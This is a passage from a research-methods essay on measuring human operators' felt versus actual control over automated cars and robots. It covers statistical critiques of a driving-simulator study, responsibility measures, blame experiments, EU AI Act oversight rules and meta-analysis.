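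Sometimes the software can't estimate a separate slope for each person. This happened in *The pleasure of effort*, a preregistered study of how the body responds to mental challenges. The researchers dropped the slopes and then tested the simpler model on 5,000 sets of random numbers, where it gave false positives at about the right rate. But random numbers contain no differences in slope between people, so this test could not have shown whether ignoring such differences produces extra false positives. A better test would simulate people whose slopes differ but average zero.

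Differences between drivers' slopes could weaken both significant results in the driving study. Its p-values imply standard errors of about 0.10 for both slopes. If drivers' own slopes varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct standard errors would be nearer 0.14. The p-value for the link between conflict and feeling understood would rise from 0.001 to about 0.02, and the one for the link between reaction time and felt control from 0.014 to about 0.09. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has published how much the slopes vary, but anyone can estimate this by refitting the model to the public data.

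The model also has no term for the order of the drives. If drivers relax over the session, they may react later and also feel more in control. Slow reactions would then go with high ratings even if neither affected the other. Randomising the order of the modes keeps this drift from biasing the comparison between modes, but the drift can still distort the link between a rating and a metric.

### Negative in each person, positive across people

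A random intercept does not fully separate two different questions. One is whether a person feels less in control on runs in which they intervene more. The other is whether people who generally intervene more also generally feel less in control. The answers can have opposite signs, as in these invented data from two robot operators:

| Run | A: interventions | A: felt control | B: interventions | B: felt control |
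|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

For each operator, one more intervention goes with a rating one point lower, perhaps because more goes wrong in runs with many interventions. But B intervenes more than A and feels more in control, perhaps because B is more confident. B's averages are 5 interventions and 4 rating points higher than A's, which gives a slope of +0.8 between operators. A single line fitted to all six points, ignoring which operator each came from, has a slope of +0.63, even though the slope within each operator is −1.

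To separate the two, researchers split the metric into each person's average and the deviation from it:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_W\,(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i) + \beta_B\,\bar{x}_i + u_i + e_{ij}$$

β_W is the link within people and β_B the link across people. Here β_W is −1, β_B is 0.8 and β₀ is 1.6. For B's third run, the formula gives 1.6 − 1 × (9 − 8) + 0.8 × 8 = 7, which is B's actual rating. With only two operators, of course, the slope across people rests on two points and is worthless as evidence.

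Such reversals happen in real data too. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, reanalysed an experiment in which 11 people searched for targets on a screen in four blocks of 288 trials. Within people, slower blocks tended to have fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.41 between speed and accuracy. Across people, the correlation was +0.59, though with only 11 people it was not significant (p = 0.06). Treating the 44 blocks as if they came from 44 different people gave a correlation of +0.38 and a misleading p-value of 0.01. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that such reversals are more common than psychologists think, and most likely when researchers draw conclusions about individuals from differences between groups or people.

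If researchers don't split the metric into within-person and between-person parts, its slope mixes the two links. *To center or not to center?* (Hamaker and Grasman, 2015) quotes a textbook that calls the result "an uninterpretable blend." In the paper's simulations, the true slope was 0.3 within people and 1 across them. The split model recovered the within-person slope of 0.30, while the unsplit model gave estimates from 0.32 to 0.49, depending on how much of the remaining variation was between people rather than between occasions.

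George and colleagues standardised their metrics, but the formula they report does not separate differences between drivers from changes within each driver, so their slopes may mix the two. The link between conflict and feeling understood could come partly from drivers who fight the wheel on every drive and never feel understood. The puzzling link between slow reactions and felt control could come partly from calm drivers who always react late and rate their control highly. A new model with the metrics split this way would show how much of each link remains within drivers.

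### Another look at the published tables

When the variables are unrelated, each test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across 15 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%. The tests in the driving study share participants and metrics, so they are not independent and the true figure may differ, but one significant result among 15 is unremarkable by itself.

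The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0033 for 15 tests. The conflict result (p = 0.001) passes, but the reaction-time result (p = 0.014) does not. *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* (2026) notes that many statisticians consider this correction too strict when tests are correlated. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* describes the methods of Holm and of Benjamini and Hochberg as more powerful. Neither method changes the outcome here, because the second-smallest of the 15 p-values would have to be below 0.0036 under Holm's method and 0.0067 under Benjamini and Hochberg's.

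The result that needed the most explaining may therefore not need an explanation, but it hasn't been refuted. A new sample could test it as a single prediction, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

The significance threshold for the eight comparisons between modes is 0.00625. The differences in reaction time, maximum torque and takeovers meet it, but the difference in time to collision (p = 0.03) does not. The exploratory analysis estimated 63 slopes three times each, for a total of 189 estimates. About nine of these would be significant by chance if no links existed.

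One row in the table of ratings looks like a misprint. For takeovers and feeling responsible, George and colleagues report a slope of 0.182 with a p-value of 0.900. The standard error in the two other rows on takeovers works out at about 0.13, and a similar standard error here would give a p-value of roughly 0.15. Perhaps the slope should be 0.018 or the p-value 0.090, but the prediction fails with either correction.

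A harder problem is that several metrics come from the same signal. The driver's torque on the wheel determines torque conflict and maximum torque, and helps determine when a takeover has happened and when a reaction begins. In a model with all nine metrics, the slope for conflict compares drives that differ in conflict but match on the other eight metrics, such as maximum torque and number of takeovers. Such drives may be rare and odd. If two metrics correlate at 0.8, the standard error of each slope is about 1.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Controlling for another variable can also reverse, weaken or strengthen an association, as Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) explain in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*.

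This suggests another reading of the reaction-time result. Slow reactions normally bring the car closer to the motorcycle, but the model also includes minimum time to collision, so its reaction-time effect is a comparison between late and early reactors who came equally close. A driver who reacts late but comes no closer has corrected effectively and might well feel in control.

That reading depends on which model produced the table. The formula in the methods section includes all the metrics together, while the one in the table's caption includes a single behavioural metric. If George and colleagues fitted each metric separately, the worry about shared signals largely disappears. Publishing both versions, along with the correlations among the metrics, would be useful.

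Reaction time and takeovers are defined differently in the two modes, which also affects the slopes. The term for control mode removes the average difference between modes, but the model still assumes that one more takeover means the same in both. Separate models for each mode avoid this assumption, but they can't show that the modes differ. George and colleagues report a significant link between conflict and felt control only under shared control, but a link can be significant in one mode and not in the other even if it is equally strong in both. To test whether the slopes differ, researchers would have to add an interaction between conflict and mode to the joint model.

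### What 24 people can and can't reveal

*Power* is the probability that a study finds a link of a given size if the link exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 24 people and one pair of averages each, a study has 80% power only if the correlation across people is at least about 0.54. Few links between questionnaires and behaviour are that strong. To find a correlation of 0.3 with the same power, the study would need about 85 people.

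Links within people are easier to find because every drive counts. Bakdash and Marusich show that researchers can use ordinary power tables for them if they replace the usual degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information the data contain, with:

$$N(k-1) - 1$$

A within-person correlation has N(k − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom, where N is the number of people and k is the number of trials per person. For 24 people with eight drives each, this is 24 × 7 − 1 = 167, compared with 22 for a correlation between people's averages. With 167 degrees of freedom, a within-person correlation of about 0.2 is enough for 80% power, or just under 0.3 with the Bonferroni threshold for 15 tests.

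This calculation only works if the link is about the same for everyone. If the link is strong in some drivers and reversed in others, more drives by the same people help little, and researchers need more people. The calculation also covers only one metric at a time, not nine that overlap. For full mixed models, *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) recommends simulation because no practical formula exists. The researcher generates artificial data with a link of the expected size, runs the planned analysis, repeats both steps many times and counts how often the link is significant.

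Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments with repeated measures, such as 40 people responding to 40 words. The driving study has 96 drives per mode. The comparison is a little unfair because their recommendation is for experiments on quick responses to words, and a silent failure during a drive can have a much larger effect. However, a participant can respond to 40 words in a minute or two, and 40 drives would take over an hour even without any questions.

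Published slopes from small studies also tend to exaggerate the true ones, because only unusually large estimates reach significance when power is low. Anyone planning to replicate the conflict result should therefore assume a slope closer to zero than −0.34.

### From a link to a cause

Even a reliable within-person link doesn't show that torque conflict makes drivers feel misunderstood. A driver who already feels misunderstood may push harder and so create the conflict, or a badly timed return to the lane may cause both.

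To support a causal claim, researchers have to vary the conflict between driver and automation themselves. They could make the wheel's resistance light on some drives and heavy on others, in random order and with the same stored path. If drivers feel less understood when the wheel is heavy, resistance is a cause. To separate resistance from disagreement about where to go, the researchers could also record each driver's path during the manual baseline and have the automation follow it, instead of a stranger's path, on half of the automated drives. If drivers still feel misunderstood when the wheel is light but the path is a stranger's, the path itself matters.

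Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, used a design of this kind with 27 people who operated a robot arm to pick up objects. The arm's movement was a weighted mix of two commands:

$$u^* = \alpha u_r + (1-\alpha)u_h$$

Here u_r is the assistant's command, u_h the human's, and α the assistant's share. After a practice period, participants first worked without assistance (α = 0) and then with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99 in random order, answering a survey on each system. To check that the manipulation worked, Brooks and Szafir counted how many inputs a successful grasp took:

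| Assistant's share | Average inputs per grasp |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 |
| 0.25 | 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 65.1 |
| 0.99 | 43.6 |

Practice could explain some of the drop from the unassisted round, which always came first, but it can't easily explain the differences among the three assisted rounds, because their order was random. The check also showed that a share of 0.25 hardly changed anything (p = 0.959), so a lack of effect on the ratings at that level would prove little.

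The experiment should ideally change one property of the system at a time. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) compares controllers for a remotely operated robot. Operators rated their control at 5.65 out of 7 with the controller that uses their intent and at 3.10 with one of the two alternatives. Their ratings of predictability, responsiveness and being understood also rose, by similar or larger amounts. The choice of controller clearly affects how much control operators feel they have, but it is hard to tell which of the controller's properties is responsible.

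Researchers can't directly set some metrics, such as a driver's reaction time. They can only change something that influences it, like how early the motorcyclist comes into view, and that change may also affect the ratings in other ways.

### From whole drives to single events

Researchers could already use the recordings from the driving study to examine single moments instead of whole drives. Each drive involves overtaking nine vehicles, for a total of 72 events per driver and 1,728 in all. Researchers could calculate the conflict during each event and test whether the rating of a drive depends most on the average conflict, the worst moment or the last one. If the worst moment matters most, averages over the drive will always be weakly linked to the ratings.

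However, participants give one rating per drive, not one for each of the 1,728 events. Copying that rating onto all nine events of a drive would make it look as if there were nine times as many ratings as there are. To link events with perceptions one to one, researchers have to ask about single events, for example by replaying two of them after each drive. The model then needs a random intercept for each drive as well as for each participant, because events on the same drive share influences specific to that drive.

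### The plan for the delivery robots

In the company's experiment, each operator completes three pairs of runs with each design: two runs with the missed cane, two with the hidden cyclist and two without conflict. One run in each pair is *busy*, meaning that two other robots need help at the critical moment, and the other is *quiet*. This lets the researchers manipulate usable time instead of waiting for it to vary.

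Operators first practise with each design until they can stop and redirect a robot without hesitating. They then steer a single robot by hand for five minutes, and repeat this at the end to show the effect of practice. The order of the 12 runs varies between operators, and each order is paired with one in which the designs are swapped. A Latin square determines which of the six robots meets the pedestrian. Operators answer three questions in each run, then complete a closing questionnaire about which design they preferred and when they felt unable to keep up.

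Before recruiting anyone, the researchers register three predictions, one for each metric, with a threshold of 0.05/3 = 0.017. The model for the first is:

time rating ~ usable time relative to own average + own average usable time + design + situation + run number + (1 + usable time relative to own average | participant)

The last bracket gives each operator their own baseline and slope. The prediction about right decisions needs a version of the model for yes-or-no outcomes. The term for the situation is important in the prediction about blame because an operator can gain more than a metre in a run with a missed cane but hardly anything in a run without conflict.

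Only the eight runs with a conflict have a usable time. With 40 operators, that gives up to 320 pairs of ratings and times, enough to detect a within-person correlation of about 0.19 with 80% power if the correlation is similar for everyone. The researchers should confirm this with a simulation in which the slopes vary somewhat between operators.

The researchers should also decide in advance what to do when an operator answers "I didn't notice the situation" instead of giving a rating. Leaving those runs out would remove many of the cases in which the operator had the least time, and could make a hectic design look comfortable. The researchers should therefore analyse whether operators noticed the situation as a separate outcome, and compare it between busy and quiet runs. Because the researchers chose which runs were busy, a difference would come from the workload rather than from some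 operators being more likely to miss things.

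## Why do felt control and actual control come apart?

In a busy run, an operator may rate "I had enough time to change what robot 4 did" at 9 out of 10, although no command could have widened the pass by the time they looked at that robot. Another operator may answer 2 with ten seconds to spare. *Felt control* is how much control operators report, and *actual control* is how far they could and did influence the outcome. Either can be high or low, and each combination has its own danger:

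| Felt | Actual | Case | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A driver knows the car sometimes misses motorcycles, watches for them and can steer away | The driver stays just as confident after a software update changes what the car misses |
| High | Low | A remote operator presses "stop", unaware that the command takes four seconds to arrive | Nobody asks for a better design until there is an accident |
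| Low | High | A nurse may overrule a triage recommendation but believes that only doctors can | She leaves an error alone that she could have corrected |
| Low | Low | A person watches an agent allocate every hospital bed | The hospital holds that person responsible anyway |

The remote operator and the nurse both misjudge how much control they have. A researcher who used only a questionnaire would conclude that the operator had more control than the nurse.

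### How much does the human add?

To detect such errors, researchers need a measure of actual control that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University proposed one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). It measures causal responsibility, here meaning the human's actual contribution to what the human and the machine produce together.

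The measure uses *entropy*, written H, which is the uncertainty about something before it is known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If Y is the automation's output and Z is the action the human then takes, the human's share is:

$$\text{human share} = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action before the automation's output is known, and the numerator is what remains afterwards. Suppose a worker accepts half of all items and rejects the other half, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. If the worker follows the aid's recommendation 90% of the time, whichever it is, the remaining uncertainty is:

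$$H(Z \mid Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$$

The worker's share is therefore 47%, although the worker departs from the recommendation only 10% of the time. The share is this high because someone who knows the recommendation still can't predict which items the worker will decide differently. If the worker followed the aid 99% of the time, the share would fall to 8%.

Douer and Meyer suggest that this share can also measure meaningful human control, assuming that such control requires the human to have some causal responsibility. A share near zero is a bad sign, but a high share isn't enough to show meaningful control, since a worker who ignored the items and tossed a coin would score 100%. The share can underestimate the contribution of someone who works independently, because two good inspectors will often agree without consulting each other. It is also an average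 over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular accident.

### What participants thought they contributed

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared three values for a person's share in decisions made with an automated aid: the share a perfectly rational person would contribute, the share participants actually contributed, and the share they reported. Sixty students played factory quality inspectors. On each trial, they saw a rectangle representing a manufactured item and decided whether to accept or reject it. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A coloured square showed how an automatic classifier had labelled the item. Participants learned after every trial whether they had decided correctly, and lost more points for accepting a defective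 item than for rejecting an intact one.

The researchers changed the overlap to make the task harder for half of the participants, who could be right about 69% of the time on their own, compared with 87% for the others. Everyone completed 100 trials with a weak classifier that was right 69% of the time and 100 with a strong one that was right 87% of the time. After working with each classifier, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had used its indications, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. The researchers calculated felt contribution by reversing the first two ratings and averaging all three.

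In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder version of the task with two strong classifiers. One weighted missed defects and false alarms the same way the participants' payoffs did. The other was extremely cautious, flagging 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones.

| Participants | Classifier | Rational share | Actual share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
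| Harder task | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier task | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier task | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Harder task, second experiment | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Harder task, second experiment | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Felt and actual contribution mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.943 across the six averages. Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their own contribution quite accurately. This is good evidence that people notice large differences between machines. But six averages can't show whether the participants who contributed most within a condition also felt they had contributed most.

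The researchers also report that the normalised averages of felt and actual contribution were identical in the second experiment. If they normalised in the usual way, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, this was bound to happen, because with only two conditions, any two measures that change in the same direction become identical.

Participants on the harder task with a strong classifier contributed far more than they should have. They overestimated their own ability relative to the classifier's and overruled it too often. Together, the participants and the classifier performed at a level equivalent to about 84% accuracy, so the participants would have done better by copying the classifier.

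To find out where felt contribution came from, Douer and Meyer used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect runs through other measured variables. In the first experiment, 71% of the effect on felt contribution was indirect, running through three variables. Half of this indirect effect ran through participants' opinion of the classifier, and the rest was split almost equally between their actual contribution and their opinion of their own ability. In the second experiment, participants' opinion of the classifier accounted for about three-quarters of the indirect effect.

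Felt and actual control may differ because people infer how much they contributed mainly from how good the machine seems. If so, their sense of control is accurate only while their opinion of the machine is. The inspectors could form an accurate opinion because they got feedback after every decision. A driver whose car has handled the last 10,000 kilometres without an obvious mistake gets hardly any feedback on how it would deal with a rare hazard. This explanation is tentative because participants rated the classifier and their own contribution in the same questionnaire, which may have caused the two ratings to correlate.

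Participants also rated the statement that "a human remains responsible" when aided by the classifier. On the harder task with the strong classifier, they gave it an average of 4.3, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer normalised both sets of averages and concluded that people judge another person's responsibility much like their own. But the two questions differ, and normalising removes the difference in overall level between the two sets of ratings. Participants may have thought that a person can remain responsible for a job while contributing little to it.

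A better comparison needs someone who watches the task without doing it, because people who use a system may perceive responsibility differently from observers, a group that includes crash investigators and juries. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) therefore studied participants in pairs, each with an actor and an observer.

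### What operators fail to notice

Operators can't report what they have missed. A driver who hasn't seen a motorcyclist has no reason to rate their own awareness as low. Mica Endsley examined the difference between rated and tested situation awareness in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*.

The estimated size of any such effect depends on which results are included. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised a different synthesis by Endsley (2019), on how awareness relates to performance, for using statistical significance to select published effects. They calculate that this inflated the average by 56%, so a true average correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.47.

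*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and finds a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Operators may therefore know least when several machines need help at once. Their actual control then falls, but their ratings of control will fall with it only if they realise that they are missing something.

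Felt responsibility can also change while authority stays the same. *Check the box!*, a paper on personnel selection with AI, describes *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people who share a task feel less responsible for it because they unconsciously delegate some responsibility to their co-workers. This also happens when people share a task with an automated system. A recruiter may feel less responsible for rejecting an applicant once software has scored the interview, even though the recruiter can overrule every score.

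Sometimes, however, felt and actual control only seem to come apart, because noise in a behavioural measure weakens the link just as noise in the ratings does. Such a measure can separate two designs very clearly and still be poor at ranking people. Suppose drivers' typical reaction times have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, while each driver's own reactions vary from drive to drive with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. The reliability of one drive as a measure of the driver is:

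$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.2$$

If the rating of control has a reliability of 0.5 and reaction time in a single drive has a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.6 between them across drivers would appear as only 0.6 × √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.19. Averaging reaction time over four drives raises its reliability to 0.5 and the expected correlation to 0.30, if the rating's reliability stays at 0.5. A weak correlation between ratings and behaviour is therefore poor evidence that people misjudge their control, unless the study also reports how reliable both measures are.

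### Blame for drivers who could not take over

Other people's judgements of an operator's responsibility can also fail to match the operator's actual control. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people with driving licences and analysed 238 responses. Each participant read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn, whose car had driven itself for a long time, met an unknown situation and told her to take over immediately. She failed and the car crashed. Robyn was paying full attention in one version, and in the other four she was distracted, briefly or for longer, because she had chosen to use the entertainment system or because her mind had wandered.

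Participants understood that distraction reduced Robyn's control. The published coefficients imply that they rated a distracted Robyn's awareness about 46 points lower on a 100-point scale than an attentive Robyn's, and her ability to take over about 35 points lower. But they did not blame her less when they rated her less able to take over. The estimated slope was 0.07 points of responsibility per point of ability, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.23. Even at the upper end of that interval, a 35-point drop in ability would reduce blame by only about 8 points. Participants blamed Robyn far more than the car or its manufacturer in every version, and blamed her about as much when her mind wandered as when she was looking for a podcast.

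Beckers and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable, because responsibility should not exceed ability and people are known to be bad at supervising automation for long periods. But many participants wrote that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have known from the manual what it required of her. Their reasoning resembles the case for blaming a drunk driver, whose responsibility comes from an earlier choice. The comparison works best for the podcast, because a wandering mind is harder to blame on a choice. It could still apply to mind-wandering if drivers who switch on the automation can be expected to know that minds wander. Most participants had little experience of such cars, and the researchers did not tell them how supervision affects attention.

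A related set of experiments suggests why people put so little blame on the manufacturer. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked 628 people across three studies to judge humans and machines that followed or broke norms in driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine, and in the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Robyn's car had asked for help, as designed, so people judging her case may have seen her as the only one who had done something wrong. If so, describing the demand for constant vigilance as a design fault might shift some of the blame away from her. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether such information would change people's minds.

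Both sets of experiments asked observers to judge drivers in written stories, so neither shows how drivers in such a crash would judge themselves. They show that low ability may do little to protect a driver from blame, even from people who recognise it.

### Is the feeling part of control, a sign of it or a danger?

There is a good argument that felt control is part of meaningful control. A driver whose hand is resting on the wheel might stop the car from steering around an obstacle without realizing it. The driver has a large influence on what happens, but because they are unaware of it, they can't answer for it in the way the tracing condition requires, and having more influence would not change that.

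But the argument establishes only that operators must know what control they have, and they can feel in control without knowing this. For example, a driver may feel in charge of a car that does not respond to the steering wheel.

Felt control might instead be a useful but sometimes wrong measure of actual control. In the factory task, it did follow large differences in actual contribution, and asking operators takes much less work than rerunning every event. Operators may also notice problems that nobody thought to log, such as a button that is hard to find in a hurry. But in the triage experiment, self-rated control did not change significantly when participants lost all authority, though the wording may explain that. Ratings also have to be checked against actual control in the conditions where people will use them. If felt control depends mainly on how good the machine seems, it may be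 least accurate for new and impressive machines, which most need testing.

The most suspicious view is that felt control becomes a hazard as soon as it exceeds an operator's actual ability to intervene. Operators who believe they can always step in have less reason to watch closely or to refuse to supervise another robot. A manufacturer that optimises for high ratings may also find it easier to make operators feel in control than to give them control, for instance with a steering wheel that yields pleasantly to the driver on roads where nothing goes wrong.

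Crash reports are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers crashes from 2015 to 2025. Reports named distracted driving as a contributing factor in 28.7% of crashes involving these vehicles, compared with 9.8% for other motor vehicles. But journalists may look harder for distraction when a car can partly drive itself, and the data don't show how much control the drivers thought they had.

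Feeling too little control is also risky. Douer and Meyer warn that operators who correctly feel they have no significant effect may lose the motivation to act when they should, or may interfere more than necessary to get involved again. Lowering everyone's confidence would therefore be a poor remedy for false confidence. The aim should be for operators to feel about as much control as they have.

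### What a mismatch justifies

An operator's rating can differ from a metric without the operator being mistaken. In the driving simulator, slow reactions went with higher felt control, but reaction time doesn't measure how much control the drivers had.

If operators overestimate their control, the company can't use their ratings as evidence that its design works, and their confidence doesn't make them responsible for what they couldn't prevent. Responsibility depends on where the false belief came from. The company is responsible if its demonstrations hid a four-second delay in the stop command, whereas an operator who skipped the training session that explained the delay is partly responsible.

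When operators underestimate their control, they need information and practice more than they need new powers. A second override button wouldn't help the nurse if she believes she isn't allowed to use the first.

An operator's role may not match their contribution. Douer and Meyer point out that operators may lack the authority their duties require, or may have full authority but little effect on the outcome. A driver in thick fog who depends on the car's sensors may have full authority to steer but too little information to steer well. In such cases, the company has to give the operator better information or a more useful task, or stop presenting them as the safeguard.

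### Ability or feeling in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article does not require overseers to feel in control, so a provider could not show compliance with high ratings of felt control alone.

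Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing overseers' state of mind when it requires that they be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers who feel very much in control may be less likely to recognise this weakness in themselves. Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

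Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment and emergency patient triage. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act excludes purely military systems. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 14 does not bind their makers directly, but the EU has to take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes new rules for automated vehicles.

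Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but Douer and Meyer point out that an organisation can seem to comply by adding a person whose share of the decision is close to zero.

### Measuring the gap itself

If operators should feel about as much control as they have, researchers could measure the difference directly. But this requires the rating and the metric to use the same scale, which they rarely do. In the factory task, participants' felt contribution was 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a quarter of the way up, while their actual share was 46%. This 21-point difference doesn't show that they underestimated themselves, because nothing makes a quarter of the rating scale equivalent to a quarter of the uncertainty.

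It is easier to ask about something that researchers can check. In the delivery-robot experiment, they could replay an event and ask, "When you first noticed this robot, could you still have changed how it passed the pedestrian?" The operator also points to the moment of noticing, and the researcher reruns the simulation from there with the best available command. An operator's answers for 20 events might look like this:

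| | Could have changed the pass | Could not have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered "yes"** | 7 | 5 |
| **Answered "no"** | 5 | 3 |

The operator claimed control in 12 of the 20 events and had it in 12, so the average gap is zero. But half of the answers are wrong. In five events the operator claimed control without having it (false confidence), and in five the operator had control without claiming it (missed opportunities). If the answers were unrelated to the facts, the operator would be expected to claim control correctly in 12 × 12/20 = 7.2 events, and the actual count is 7. The researcher should therefore report false confidence and missed opportunities separately, because they cause different accidents.

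Researchers could use the same table to test a remedy. Douer and Meyer suggest giving operators continuous feedback on the system's performance, their own performance and their unique contribution, so that they can judge their responsibility better. If the feedback works, both kinds of error should become rarer. If only the number of "yes" answers rises, the feedback has made operators more confident without improving their judgment.

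The gap between felt and actual control can't replace a measure of actual control. An operator who could never have changed anything, and says so every time, makes no errors in judging their control. A company could even reduce the gap by taking control away from operators and telling them it had done so. The company should therefore first compare how often operators could have changed the pass in the *veto* and *consent* designs, and only then how often they judged this correctly.

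## How could findings from many studies be combined?

The company's experiment with 40 operators could help it choose between the *veto* and *consent* designs for its own robots, but its results would be weak evidence about a surgical robot, or even about the same robots on busier pavements. George and colleagues suggest using their six steps in many experiments to build a knowledge base of how people's perceptions of meaningful human control relate to objective metrics. They don't specify what the knowledge base would contain or how to combine the results.

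### What an entry would have to contain

If the link between torque conflict and feeling understood were the first entry, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry from the driving study |
|---|---|
| Scenario and conflict | Overtaking on a two-lane road; the car steers towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver is right |
| Property | Shared representations |
| Question | "I felt that the automated vehicle understood my intentions during the driving task", rated from 1 to 10 after each drive |
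| Metric | Driver's torque times automation's torque, with the sign reversed, averaged over the drive without torques below 0.2 newton metres |
| Condition | Haptic shared control and traded control, four drives each |
| Participants | 24 people aged 23 to 36 from a university community |
| Result | −0.34 rating points per standard deviation of conflict, standard error about 0.10, allowing for control mode and other metrics |
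| Raw data | Public, with the analysis scripts |

Leaving out any of these fields could mislead readers. Without the exact question, a researcher might treat the triage experiment's "subjective control" scale, which never mentions control, as equivalent to the drivers' statement about sufficient control. Without the metric's definition, reaction times measured to different events would look comparable. The entry should also state whether the link holds within people or across them, because the within-person and across-person links can have opposite signs.

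The base should include failed predictions as well as successful ones. The driving study would supply 15 entries, 14 of them failed predictions. If the base included only the success, other groups might spend years retesting takeovers and steering reversals without knowing that the first attempt had found nothing.

### Pooling three invented studies

Suppose three research groups measure torque conflict and the feeling of being understood in the same way. Each group averages both over a driver's drives and correlates the averages across drivers:

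| Study | Drivers (n) | Correlation (r) | Fisher's z | Weight (n − 3) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | −0.40 | −0.424 | 21 | 11% |
| B | 60 | −0.15 | −0.151 | 57 | 29% |
| C | 120 | −0.25 | −0.255 | 117 | 60% |

A *meta-analysis* combines such results into a weighted average, in which more precise studies count for more. The precision of a correlation depends partly on its own size, so researchers first convert it to a scale on which it doesn't:

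$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On this scale, the variance of a study's result is about 1/(n − 3), so each study is weighted by n − 3. The weighted average is −47.4/195 = −0.243, which converts back to a correlation of −0.24. The standard error of the weighted average is 1/√195 = 0.072, which gives a 95% interval of −0.37 to −0.10 when converted back to correlations.

The three studies together are fairly good evidence for the link, although only study C's result is statistically significant by itself. Someone who only counted significant results would find one in three and might doubt the link.

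So far the calculation assumes that all three studies estimate the same true correlation. That is rarely safe, because one group may have used a heavier steering wheel and another may have recruited older drivers. A *random-effects* meta-analysis allows the true values to differ and estimates their average. If their variance is τ², a study's weight becomes:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{n_i - 3} + \tau^2}$$

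To estimate τ², researchers measure how far the results scatter around the weighted average:

$$Q = \sum (n_i - 3)(z_i - \bar{z})^2$$

If the studies differed only by chance, Q would average about 2, one less than the number of studies. Here Q is 1.18, so the usual estimate of τ² is zero and the result stays the same.

However, three studies are unlikely to reveal moderate differences between their true values. If those values varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the z scale, Q would still average only about 3.1, and a value of 1.18 would not be unusual. The interval would then widen to between −0.41 and −0.06.

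The method matters more when the studies disagree. If study C had found +0.10 instead, Q would be 6.1 and the estimated τ about 0.2. Study C's share of the weight would fall from 60% to 42%, because a large sample gives a precise estimate of only one of several true values. The average would be −0.11, with an interval from −0.37 to +0.17. In that case, finding out why study C differed would be more useful than knowing the average.

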